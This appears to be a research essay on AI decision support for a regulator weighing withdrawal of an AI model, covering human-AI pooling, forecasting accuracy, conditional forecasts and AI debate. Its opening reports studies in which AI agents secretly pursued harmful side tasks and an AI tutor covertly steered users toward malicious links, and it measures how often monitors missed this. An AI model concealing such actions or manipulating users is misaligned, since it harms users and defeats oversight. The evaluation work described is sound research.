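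One group of those questions used records of AI agents doing routine office work, where some of the agents were secretly carrying out a second, harmful task. GPT-5-mini misjudged about 40% of these records, and its confidence stayed high throughout. Recalibrating can't help when confidence carries no information about which judgments are wrong. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, because a person ought to see incidents in which an AI system concealed what it was doing.

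The type of case might be a better guide than confidence to who should review it. In another group of records, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to do something risky. The cases that only people caught involved social manipulation, such as steering the conversation towards somebody's email address, while those that only the AI caught involved technical threats, such as suspicious links. An office could send the two types to different reviewers. But the researchers noticed this pattern by reading the cases afterwards, so it needs testing on new ones.

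Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about. They measured the results on 122 of these questions. The AI got 37.7% of them right.

In one version, people saw the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own. The formula shows where the gain came from. When the AI was right, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. With the advice, then,

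0.377 × 0.609 + 0.623 × 0.246 ≈ 0.383.

The advice mainly helped people accept right answers, and when the AI was wrong, they still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. The section on presenting advice discusses whether a different interface could prevent that.

In the other version, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to a person and assembled the final answer. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 26.3%. The method helped with questions about long stories, where the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, although there were only 16 such questions. It failed on every question about deception. In one record, the tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link, but the AI split the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An adviser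 that divides an incident report into technical questions could similarly overlook whether the developer's account is true.

Neither form of help raised the combined score on the full test above 69.3%. A regulator shouldn't settle the matter on that figure, because the participants were not specialists, and even the "unaided" ones could consult the web and other AI tools. Trained officials might correct more errors, but today's best models are much stronger than GPT-5-mini and would leave fewer to correct.

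### Pooling separate judgements

Routing picks one judge for each case, while pooling collects separate judgements from people and AI on every case and combines them by a fixed rule, such as a vote. Some of the best evidence for pooling comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

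The researchers took 2,133 written descriptions of medical cases, for which physicians had already submitted 40,762 diagnoses, each a single answer or a ranked list. Five AI models from the 2024 generation listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. Software converted every diagnosis to a standard medical code, so that two names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate the source of the diagnosis had been on a separate fifth of the cases, and added up the results.

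One physician combined with one model did better than either alone. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, yet adding physicians still improved the result because physicians and models made different errors. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it 30–38% of the time, and a group of five physicians did so 55–65% of the time. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were also less likely to give the same wrong answer than two models were. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, wrong answers tended to differ, so points accumulated on the right ones.

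Pooling can work where advising fails because nobody has to judge whether the AI is right. People only have to judge the case. The method tested in *Beyond AI advice*, in which a second person breaks the tie if the first disagrees with the AI, makes this easy to see. Suppose that the question has two possible answers, that each person is right with probability h, and that all errors are independent. If the AI is right, the result is wrong only when both people are wrong, so a = 1 − (1 − h)². If the AI is wrong, the result is right only when both people are right, so b = h². Putting these into the earlier condition and rearranging gives

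(h / (1 − h))² > p / (1 − p).

For two people to improve on the AI, the square of each person's odds of being right must exceed the AI's odds. An AI that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so each person needs odds of more than 2 to 1, or about 67% accuracy. An AI that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, so each person needs about 81% accuracy. Two people can therefore improve on the AI even if each is clearly worse than it. The person in the table, working from advice, had to catch 95% of the errors made by the AI that is right 95% of the time.

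Real errors are not independent, but the ten data sets in *Beyond AI advice* show the same mechanism. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while tie-breakers who did not see the advice sided with the AI 71% of the time. Pooling did worse when the AI was wrong, because people rejected its advice 80% of the time and tie-breakers sided against it only 47% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so pooling still beat advice by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

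These people mostly erred by ignoring good advice, whereas those in the experiment by Xu and colleagues often accepted bad advice. Both groups had trouble telling good advice from bad.

Pooling has its own drawbacks. A second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. Pooling also doesn't always beat the AI alone. On a set of hotel reviews where the AI was 87% accurate and people 51%, the formula gives a pooled accuracy of only about 70%. And a vote can only select an answer already given. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person and an AI that exchange information may settle on an option neither had proposed. For example, the official and the adviser might together think of disabling one feature of the model, which would spare the hospitals.

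The person and the AI also have to form their judgements separately. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which an AI model's answer included all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. An official who gives the AI a provisional view before asking for its opinion may get the same view back.

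Some cases are hard for both the clinician and the model, even when they work separately. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this before adopting a tool, by counting the past cases on which both were right, only the clinician was wrong, only the model was wrong, or both were wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 0.7% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), so they fail together about twice as often as expected. Because both are wrong on 1.5% of these cases, no rule that chooses between their answers can be right on more than 98.5%.

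A regulator could use the same four counts but could not prove independence with them. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected rate, and treating the audit as too small if the margin of error includes that limit. At the error rates in the example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A regulator would probably have a few dozen settled incidents at most.

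AI advice can make people's errors less alike. In a cancer diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors with one another than unaided people did. They were also more accurate, and taking a majority vote improved their accuracy more. This may be because unaided novices share misconceptions that good advice corrects. The experiment compared people's errors only with one another's, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors matched the AI's.

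It is also unclear how far the medical results extend. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a co-author suggests that the approach could transfer to law, disaster response and climate policy. But Zöller and colleagues simulated their groups from individual answers to written cases, which editors may have picked partly for their teaching value. They think the gains are probably an upper limit for real practice. The strongest model gained least from the physicians, so a current model might gain even less. Every case also had a correct diagnosis, while a decision to withdraw an AI model has no comparable correct answer.

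Pooling therefore helps the official most with the forecast. Colleagues and the AI could each estimate the chance of a second incident before seeing one another's figures, and the office could later check whether the combined estimate was better than the AI's alone.

### Keeping a person in charge at a cost

Suppose the adviser is right 95% of the time, and the official accepts 95% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. Together they are right about 91% of the time, so keeping the official in charge leads to nearly 38 more wrong decisions per 1,000 than following the adviser every time. An institution might accept that for several reasons.

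Accountability is one reason to leave a decision to a person. *Beyond AI advice* notes that the law can hold a human expert responsible for a decision, but not an algorithm. If an official orders a hospital to cut a service, the people it serves can demand reasons, appeal against the order and have the official removed if the reasons are bad.

Many decisions also depend on values. The chance of a second incident is a matter of fact, but whether a 20% chance justifies cutting off hospitals depends on how much weight each harm deserves. Xu and colleagues argue that people are most needed for such judgements in unfamiliar situations, where an AI cannot reliably work out what people want.

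Accuracy figures may also be unavailable where they matter most. Nobody can check whether past withdrawals were right, because we don't know what would have happened otherwise. An AI's 95% accuracy on questions with known answers may be weak evidence of how well it judges such decisions. If the decision concerns another AI system, the AI adviser may share that system's blind spots.

The formula also counts every error equally. In this example, the official repairs 10 errors per 1,000 cases and introduces 47.5. The team is less accurate than the tool alone, but it does less damage if the repaired errors would have been, on average, more than about five times as harmful as the introduced ones. That might happen if officials are good at noticing disastrous recommendations, but an office would have to check this against its own cases.

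The objection to keeping people in control of a decision that a more accurate procedure could make is that their mistakes harm others. It's hard to justify an avoidable mistake to the person it harmed by saying that it preserved human control. People may also have control only in name. An official who defers to the AI, letting its advice settle nearly every choice, takes the blame for judgements made by someone else's software. *Beyond AI advice* calls this a paradox because advice leaves people the final say but can erode their ability to use it.

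The lack of ground truth is an equally weak argument for letting the official decide, because without it nobody can show that the official's overrides improve decisions. Decisions can also reflect human values without a person deciding every case. Elected or appointed people could set the rule in advance, for example that a 30% chance of a repeat triggers restrictions, and let the AI apply it.

This reply is convincing for decisions that are frequent, similar and easy to check later, such as sorting routine incident reports by urgency. The regulator can measure all three scores for these decisions, and if officials keep making the results worse, it should stop asking them to review every case. The reply is much weaker for the withdrawal order, because such orders are rare, their results are hard to judge even afterwards, and a rule written in advance might not have mentioned hospitals.

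The regulator can score one part of the official's decision, the 20% estimate, against later events, so that estimate should come from whichever combination of people and AI has the best record, even if that is the AI alone. The official should still decide how much risk to accept and who bears it.

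## Supplying forecasts a decision maker can use

The official's 20% forecast helps only if it is accurate and could change the decision. Most research on AI forecasting deals with accuracy, because forecasts are easy to score once the outcome is known.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

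Brier score = (p − o)².

If the adviser gives a 20% chance of a second incident and none follows, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If one follows, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is their average score over many questions. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

Forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they believe. If the true chance is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 10% or 30% raises the expected score to 0.17. The extra penalty is always the square of the gap between the forecast and the true chance, here 0.1² = 0.01.

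Scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. On events with a true chance of 20%, nobody can expect to score better than 0.16, while on events with a true chance of 1%, a good forecaster scores about 0.01.

### How an AI forecasting system works

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater. They used 498 questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, to measure the effect of each step in the system.

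| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Members of the public (median) | 0.1451 |
| AI without search | 0.1230 |
| AI with search, one run | 0.1182 |
| AI with search, average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| The same, with a supervising agent | 0.1125 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 |
| Complete system, with recalibration | 0.1076 |

The system begins with a search in which a language model reads the question, chooses a query, reads the results and decides what to look up next. It gains more from searching this way than from writing three queries in advance. Search matters even more for live questions, where a model's training data is out of date. On 64 prediction-market questions from August 2025, the system scored 0.100 with search (lower is better). Without search it scored 0.361, which is worse than always answering 50%.

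A single run may miss an important article or use the wrong base rate, so the system averages the forecasts from ten independent runs. Averaging helps because the Brier score penalizes large errors heavily. If one run forecasts 0% and another 100%, their scores average 0.5 whatever happens, but the average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Averaging can't remove a mistake that every run makes.

A supervising agent then reads the reasoning behind the ten forecasts and looks for disagreements, such as two runs that used different base rates. It searches for facts that would settle them and proposes a new forecast. The system uses that forecast only if the supervisor reports high confidence, and otherwise keeps the average. The extra search appears essential. A supervisor that only read the ten forecasts and produced its own number scored 0.1168, worse than the average, because it gave too much weight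 to outliers.

Models can also review one another's work directly. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's reasoning and forecast again. Groups of three different models improved by about 4%, though the gain was clearly beyond chance in only one of two versions of the test. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

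The last step is recalibration. Language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% where 85% would be right, so the system moves every forecast away from 50%. It uses Platt scaling, which converts a probability into the logarithm of its odds, multiplies that by a constant and converts it back. With the constant Alur and colleagues chose,

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p)).

A simple correction changes a forecast of 70% to 81% and one of 20% to 8%, and leaves 50% unchanged. It improved the score more than the supervisor did.

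Tests on past questions can overstate such a system's accuracy, because a search may return an article that gives away the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that this happened in about 1.65% of search results. These leaks explain little of the result. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more suspicious search results, the score of a version without the last two steps rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

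### How good the best systems are

Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made them famous, became interested in forecasting in the 1980s, when respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Bridgewater's AI forecasting system had a small lead over superforecasters that could easily have been due to chance. On a harder set of 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, it scored 0.126, while prediction-market prices scored 0.111 (lower is better). A mixture of about two-thirds market price and one-third AI forecast scored 0.106, so the AI forecasts contained information that the market prices lacked.

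The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, meaning that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, works much like the Bridgewater system. It searches repeatedly and uses several models, with another model reviewing their reasoning. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from forecasting platforms, which often concern one-off events.

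The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the institute has to use statistics to compare them with systems that answered later questions, and it says this comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

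Another problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for questions from forecasting platforms. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than if they had copied that price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An official will rarely have a market price for the chance of a second incident. Some evidence suggests that a good system can manage without one. On 76 questions with market prices, the Bridgewater system scored 0.085 without seeing the prices, while the prices scored 0.096 (lower is better).

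The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. The result gives no reason to think the professionals were better, though it doesn't prove that the teams were equal.

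| Season | Bots' score against professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots fell further behind the professionals until mid-2025 and had nearly caught up by spring 2026. But a regulator can't assume that any given forecasting product is this good. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

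### Whether people forecast better with AI help

A system that forecasts well on its own may not improve the forecasts of the people who consult it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this with 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, participants predicted six quantities for the end of the year, such as the dollar–rouble exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea.

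Every participant had a chatbot. One group's chatbot was GPT-4-Turbo, then among the best models, which was told to reason like a superforecaster. Another group had the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

People with the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the deliberately bad one made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. But when the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the bad one was much less accurate. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, while the good one overestimated it by 20%.

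One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, explains part of this puzzle. Many people apparently confused this huge number with Bitcoin's price. The bad assistant tended to give higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the correct answer. Excluding that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated.

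Even then, the bad assistant helped. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that it did so because discussing a forecast with a capable model makes people think harder. It may simply be that participants had little idea how many AI papers appear in a month, so even a poor estimate was better than their own guess. An official who already has a reasonable estimate might gain much less. The experiment had no group without AI and did not compare people's accuracy with the assistant's, so it is evidence of augmentation at most.

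Later results are less encouraging. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot study in which 77 people in Berkeley forecast live prediction-market questions, some of them with an AI model. The average Brier score was 0.147 for people alone and 0.055 for the models alone. Ming sorted the 42 people who had AI help by how they had used it:

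- Twenty-four mostly adopted the model's answer, and scored 0.104.
- Nine used the model to check a guess they had already made, and scored 0.317.
- Nine argued back and forth with the model, and scored 0.038.

The three groups together averaged about 0.136, barely better than people without AI and much worse than the AI alone. The nine who did best were close to the market's 0.035. But the groups are tiny, and Ming formed them afterwards, so the people in the best group might have done well anyway. They were more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong. People who checked a guess did poorly, which is another reason for the official not to ask the model to confirm a provisional view.

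Two other studies favour leaving the forecast to the AI. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) gave models and 346 managers many pairs of fundraising projects and asked which project in each pair would raise more money, before the outcomes were known. The best model ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, and the best human forecaster about 60%. Combining human and AI judgements did not beat the best model. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises a large field experiment on retail demand in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast was short-term. The official's one-month question is also uncertain and short-term, but the regulator may have only a handful of similar incidents to draw on, while shops have long sales records.

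### When a forecast is worth having

Suppose withdrawing the model causes a loss of 10 units, a second incident would cause a loss of 100, and withdrawal would certainly prevent that incident. If the chance of a second incident without withdrawal is p, waiting has an expected loss of 100p. The official should therefore withdraw the model when 100p is more than 10, or p is above 10%.

Before consulting the adviser, the official puts the chance at 8%. Waiting is the better choice, with an expected loss of 8. Now suppose the adviser's forecast will be 20% with probability 0.3, or about 2.9% with probability 0.7. These average 8%, as they should if both the official's estimate and the adviser are well calibrated. At 20% the official withdraws the model and loses 10. At 2.9% the official waits and expects to lose 2.9. Before the forecast arrives, the expected loss is

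0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2.86 ≈ 5.

The forecast is therefore worth 3 units. Even a perfect forecast would be worth only 7.2 units, because the official would still lose 10 units to a withdrawal in the 8% of cases where an incident was coming.

If the adviser could only move the estimate to 7% or 9%, the official would wait in both cases, so the forecast would be useless. A large gain in accuracy can be just as useless. Suppose the official starts at 50% and a forecast moves the estimate to either 30% or 70%. The expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.21, a bigger improvement than all the steps of the Bridgewater system combined, but the official withdraws the model either way.

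A forecast's value also depends on how much harm each outcome would do. If cutting off hospitals raised the harm from withdrawal to 25, the threshold would be 25% and a forecast of 20% would no longer change the decision. Officials should therefore decide how much each harm matters before they ask for a forecast. They can then work out which forecasts would change their decision, and skip the request if none would.

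A bad forecast can be worse than none. Suppose the adviser still forecasts 20% or 2.9%, but at random, and the true chance is 8% in every case. The official then withdraws the model 30% of the time for no good reason, which raises the expected loss from 8 to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6.

Calibration near the threshold therefore matters more to the official than the average score. Recalibration with the constant √3 turns a raw forecast of 20% into 8%, which changes the decision from withdrawing to waiting. Alur and colleagues had good evidence that this correction helps on average over hundreds of varied questions, but they did not test it on AI incidents with forecasts near 10%. A regulator should ask the supplier for the forecasts before and after correction, and closely examine any case where they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

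A probability on its own is also hard to act on. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. If the 20% depends mainly on whether the customer has corrected the wrong setting, calling the customer could help more than another forecast.

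### Forecasts for each option

The calculation so far assumed that withdrawal removes the risk. In fact, customers might go back to the older model with weaker safeguards. The official needs conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an incident if the regulator takes a particular action. With invented figures:

| Option | Cost of the action | Chance of an incident | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
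| Wait | 0 | 20% | 20 |
| Impose restrictions | 3 | 8% | 11 |
| Withdraw the model | 10 | 5% | 15 |

A single forecast of 20% would have pointed to withdrawal, but restrictions are better.

An unconditional forecast can also mislead because it includes a guess about what the official will do. Suppose the chance of an incident is 40% if the official waits and zero if they withdraw the model, and the adviser thinks the two actions are equally likely. The adviser's correct unconditional forecast is 20%. An official who takes that as the risk of waiting underestimates the risk by half.

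Conditional questions also need careful wording. Regulators mostly withdraw models when the danger is serious, so an adviser might treat a withdrawal as a sign of danger and give a higher chance of an incident. The official wants to know what the withdrawal would cause, given the facts already in the file, and should state this in the question.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander lists conditional forecasting first among the field's remaining challenges. One difficulty is that once the official chooses an option from the table, nobody can ever score the forecasts for the other two. For minor incidents where two options look about equally good, the regulator could choose between them at random, which would show over time whether the adviser's conditional forecasts were right. But no one would choose at random when hospitals might lose a service.

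### Rare disasters and false security

The Brier score can barely penalize errors about rare, costly events, which gives some support to Taleb's objection that relying on forecasts leaves people exposed to extreme events. Suppose the possible incident would now cost 10,000 units and its true chance is 1%. Withdrawal still costs 10, so the threshold is 0.1% and the official should withdraw the model. If the system's raw forecast is correctly 1%, recalibration with √3 lowers it to about 0.035%. The official then waits and has an expected loss of 100 instead of 10. This error adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, too little to notice on any benchmark.

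More testing would be slow to reveal the problem, because the regulator would need about 300 similar cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such disaster. Alur and colleagues found that recalibration helped most with forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, which is no evidence that it is safe near zero. They regard it as a fault when a model stops at 95% to allow for unexpected events, but that caution may be worth keeping in forecasts about disasters.

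Refusing to use forecasts does not avoid the problem, because, as de Neufville notes, every decision contains an implicit forecast. In the original example, an official who waits without consulting anyone is acting as if the risk were below 10%. The objection is strongest against letting a low number cancel a precaution. In that example, the whole gain of 3 units came from the warning, because the official would have waited anyway and the reassuring 2.9% changed nothing. A regulator whose default is to wait can therefore act on warnings and ignore reassurance without losing any of that gain. If the default is instead to withdraw the model, the regulator gains only from reassurance, so a false low number is a greater risk.

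The official can also reduce the damage without knowing the odds. If keeping a spare system ready at hospitals cut the damage of withdrawal from 10 to 4, the official could act at a 4% risk and would depend less on a precise forecast.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can lead people to prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an AI adviser correctly forecasts, in each of 100 cases, a 20% chance of an incident if a model stays in use. The official withdraws the model each time, and no incidents follow, so the adviser looks badly calibrated. If the supplier adjusts the adviser to fit that record, its forecasts for such cases will fall towards zero. The official will then start to wait instead of withdrawing the model, and about 20 of the next 100 cases will end in an incident.

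Forecasts can change outcomes in other ways. A developer that hears about the 20% forecast might fix the weakness sooner, while an attacker might take the forecast as a sign that the weakness is still open. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems that still need methods.

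The regulator can fix part of the problem by recording what the official did after each forecast, and by scoring a forecast of what happens if it waits only when it did wait. But an official who follows the 10% rule never waits after a forecast above 10%, so the regulator could not check its adviser's warnings this way. It might learn something from similar incidents in countries whose regulators did not act.

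### Short-run questions and long-run decisions

Nearly all the evidence of AI forecasting skill comes from questions that researchers could score within months. Good Judgment makes this point about the Metaculus contests, and Alexander writes that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less traditional questions.

Alexander's own trial shows how hard it is to check a long-range forecast. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he asked a commercial system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040. Their agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that they are accurate, because all three forecasters may have relied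 on the same published facts.

The official's question about a second incident within a month has a time limit like those in the tests. It may matter more whether a withdrawal would lead developers to hide incidents over the next five years, but that is a different kind of question. The regulator could ask for forecasts of early signs, such as the number of incidents developers report voluntarily in the next six months, and could score those forecasts. A good score would not show that the early signs predict what happens in five years. For the long-run question, the official may learn more from the adviser's reasons than from its percentage.

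## Raising considerations, options and counter-arguments

A forecast only answers the question someone asked. The official asked how likely a second incident was. If it mattered more whether other customers were using the same wrong setting, even a perfect forecast would not have addressed that question. The second function in the 2021 proposal, raising crucial considerations, is meant to fill such gaps.

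### What a brief would contain

For the official's case, with invented facts, the adviser might produce this:

| Part of the brief | Entry | What the official could do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed question | How many other customers use the same setting? | Ask the developer for a count today |
| Past cases | Developers blamed customers' settings for three earlier incidents, and investigators later found a fault in the model in two of them | Treat the developer's account as unproven |
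| Base rate | After 6 of 40 reported break-ins by AI models, another followed within a month (15%) | Compare this with the adviser's 20% |
| Affected people | The firm whose systems the model entered, which the report barely mentions | Call the firm, which may have its own records |
| Option | Suspend the model only for customers who let it run their networks | Request a forecast for this option too |
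| Trade-off | Most hospitals keep the service, but the regulator has to trust the developer's list of customers | Check the list against another source |

The new option, a partial suspension, may be the most valuable entry. In the earlier comparison of waiting, restrictions and withdrawal, restrictions had the lowest expected loss, at 11 units. Suppose the partial suspension causes a loss of 4 units and leaves a 4% chance of an incident that causes a further loss of 100. Its expected loss is 4 + 0.04 × 100 = 8 units, 3 less than that of restrictions. Decision-makers would not have found this option by forecasting the original three more accurately.

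### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Researchers have tried several ways of presenting considerations, options and counter-arguments so that people think about them. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The AI adviser may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones but need not recommend any. The person picks a hypothesis to examine, and the adviser supplies the evidence for and against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working example, a web tool that shows the features of a skin image that count for and against each possible diagnosis.

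Both that tool and the main experiment on the idea measure evidence by its weight. The weight of a piece of evidence e for a hypothesis h is

weight = log₂ [P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false)].

Suppose the official wants to know whether the customer's setting caused the break-in, as the developer says. According to records, the customer changed the setting the day before, which is four times as likely if the developer is right and so has a weight of +2. But the model also probed another firm's systems from a correctly configured network, which is five times as likely if the developer is wrong and so has a weight of about −2.3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the developer is right, the weights add up to about −0.3. An official who started at even odds should now give the developer's account a probability of about 44%.

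An adviser that reported only the 44% would make it look as if there were hardly any evidence, when there are two strong pieces of evidence that conflict. An official who knows about the conflict can act on it, for instance by having someone check whether the second network was configured correctly.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI that showed people the evidence for and against each hypothesis with one that gave recommendations and one that gave only explanations. People who saw the evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI, but they were slightly more likely to reject good advice than people who received recommendations.

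*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports a much worse result from another experiment. Evidence for and against did not improve decisions, and everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer. Many participants engaged with it only superficially. The paper suggests that a better AI system, a different presentation or higher stakes might change the result. An official who has to defend the decision may read more carefully than a volunteer. Still, these two experiments don't justify assuming that people will weigh evidence just because an adviser presents it.

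### Questions and objections

An adviser can also phrase its information as a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some had no help, some read an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning, and some read the same information phrased as a question. People who got questions recognised flawed statements better than either of the other groups.

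For the official, such a question might be "If the customer chose the wrong setting, does it follow that the model would have stayed out of the other firm's systems under the right one?" This points to a gap in the developer's account without giving the official a conclusion to copy. However, the AI in the experiment was always correct, while a real adviser will sometimes ask about the wrong thing. A well-phrased question about the customer's setting could keep the official from thinking about the model at all. The participants also had the argument in front of them, whereas the official may need information that isn't in the file.

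Another problem is that group members may go along with the majority or with the AI. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that argued against either an AI's recommendation to the group or the majority's view. In some groups the model could hold a conversation, and in others it only posted objections. The researchers found some evidence that objecting to the AI's recommendation helped groups tell when to rely on it. Participants usually didn't feel they were working much harder with the devil's advocate, and they preferred the version that could converse.

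A devil's advocate therefore seems most useful against a specific piece of advice, and the regulator could run one whenever its staff are about to accept the adviser's recommendation. The benefit may fade, though, as staff learn to ignore software that they know objects to everything. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a person who really held a minority view stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. An employee who really disagrees is probably more useful than the software, so the regulator shouldn't treat the software as a replacement.

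### Two AIs before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Safety researchers first proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, on the theory that a false claim is easier to spot when an equally capable opponent attacks it. Debate can also serve as decision support.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared AI debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned side, on factual claims about COVID-19. Some judges held mainstream beliefs and others were sceptical. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The gain was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptical judges. A later version of the paper added claims about climate change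 and reported an overall gain of 4 to 10 points, depending on the subject.

Encouragingly, debate helped people who started out with the wrong belief, though it helped them least. But a consultant assigned a side will often have to argue for a falsehood, so some of the gain may come from no longer having a one-sided adviser. The result is weaker evidence that debate beats a single adviser that is trying to be accurate.

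Results on debate depend heavily on the set-up. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they could not read, while two AI debaters could read and quote it. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues used arguments written by people and found no benefit. One plausible reason for the difference is that software verified the debaters' quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment, so the judges had some facts they could trust.

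The official could use a debate to examine whether the setting caused the break-in, because that question has a true answer and the debaters can quote records. It's less clear how a debate would help with the choice to withdraw the model, since both sides could be accurate about everything and still weigh the hospitals differently. Two sides are also too few for a decision with four options, and neither debater has any reason to mention an option that would make both positions look bad.

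### Helping a divided group

If the regulator's staff disagree about how to weigh the harms, more arguments may not settle the matter. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system for this situation at Google DeepMind, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through free and equal discussion.

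Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members write criticisms of the winning statement, the system drafts revised statements from those criticisms, and the members vote on the result.

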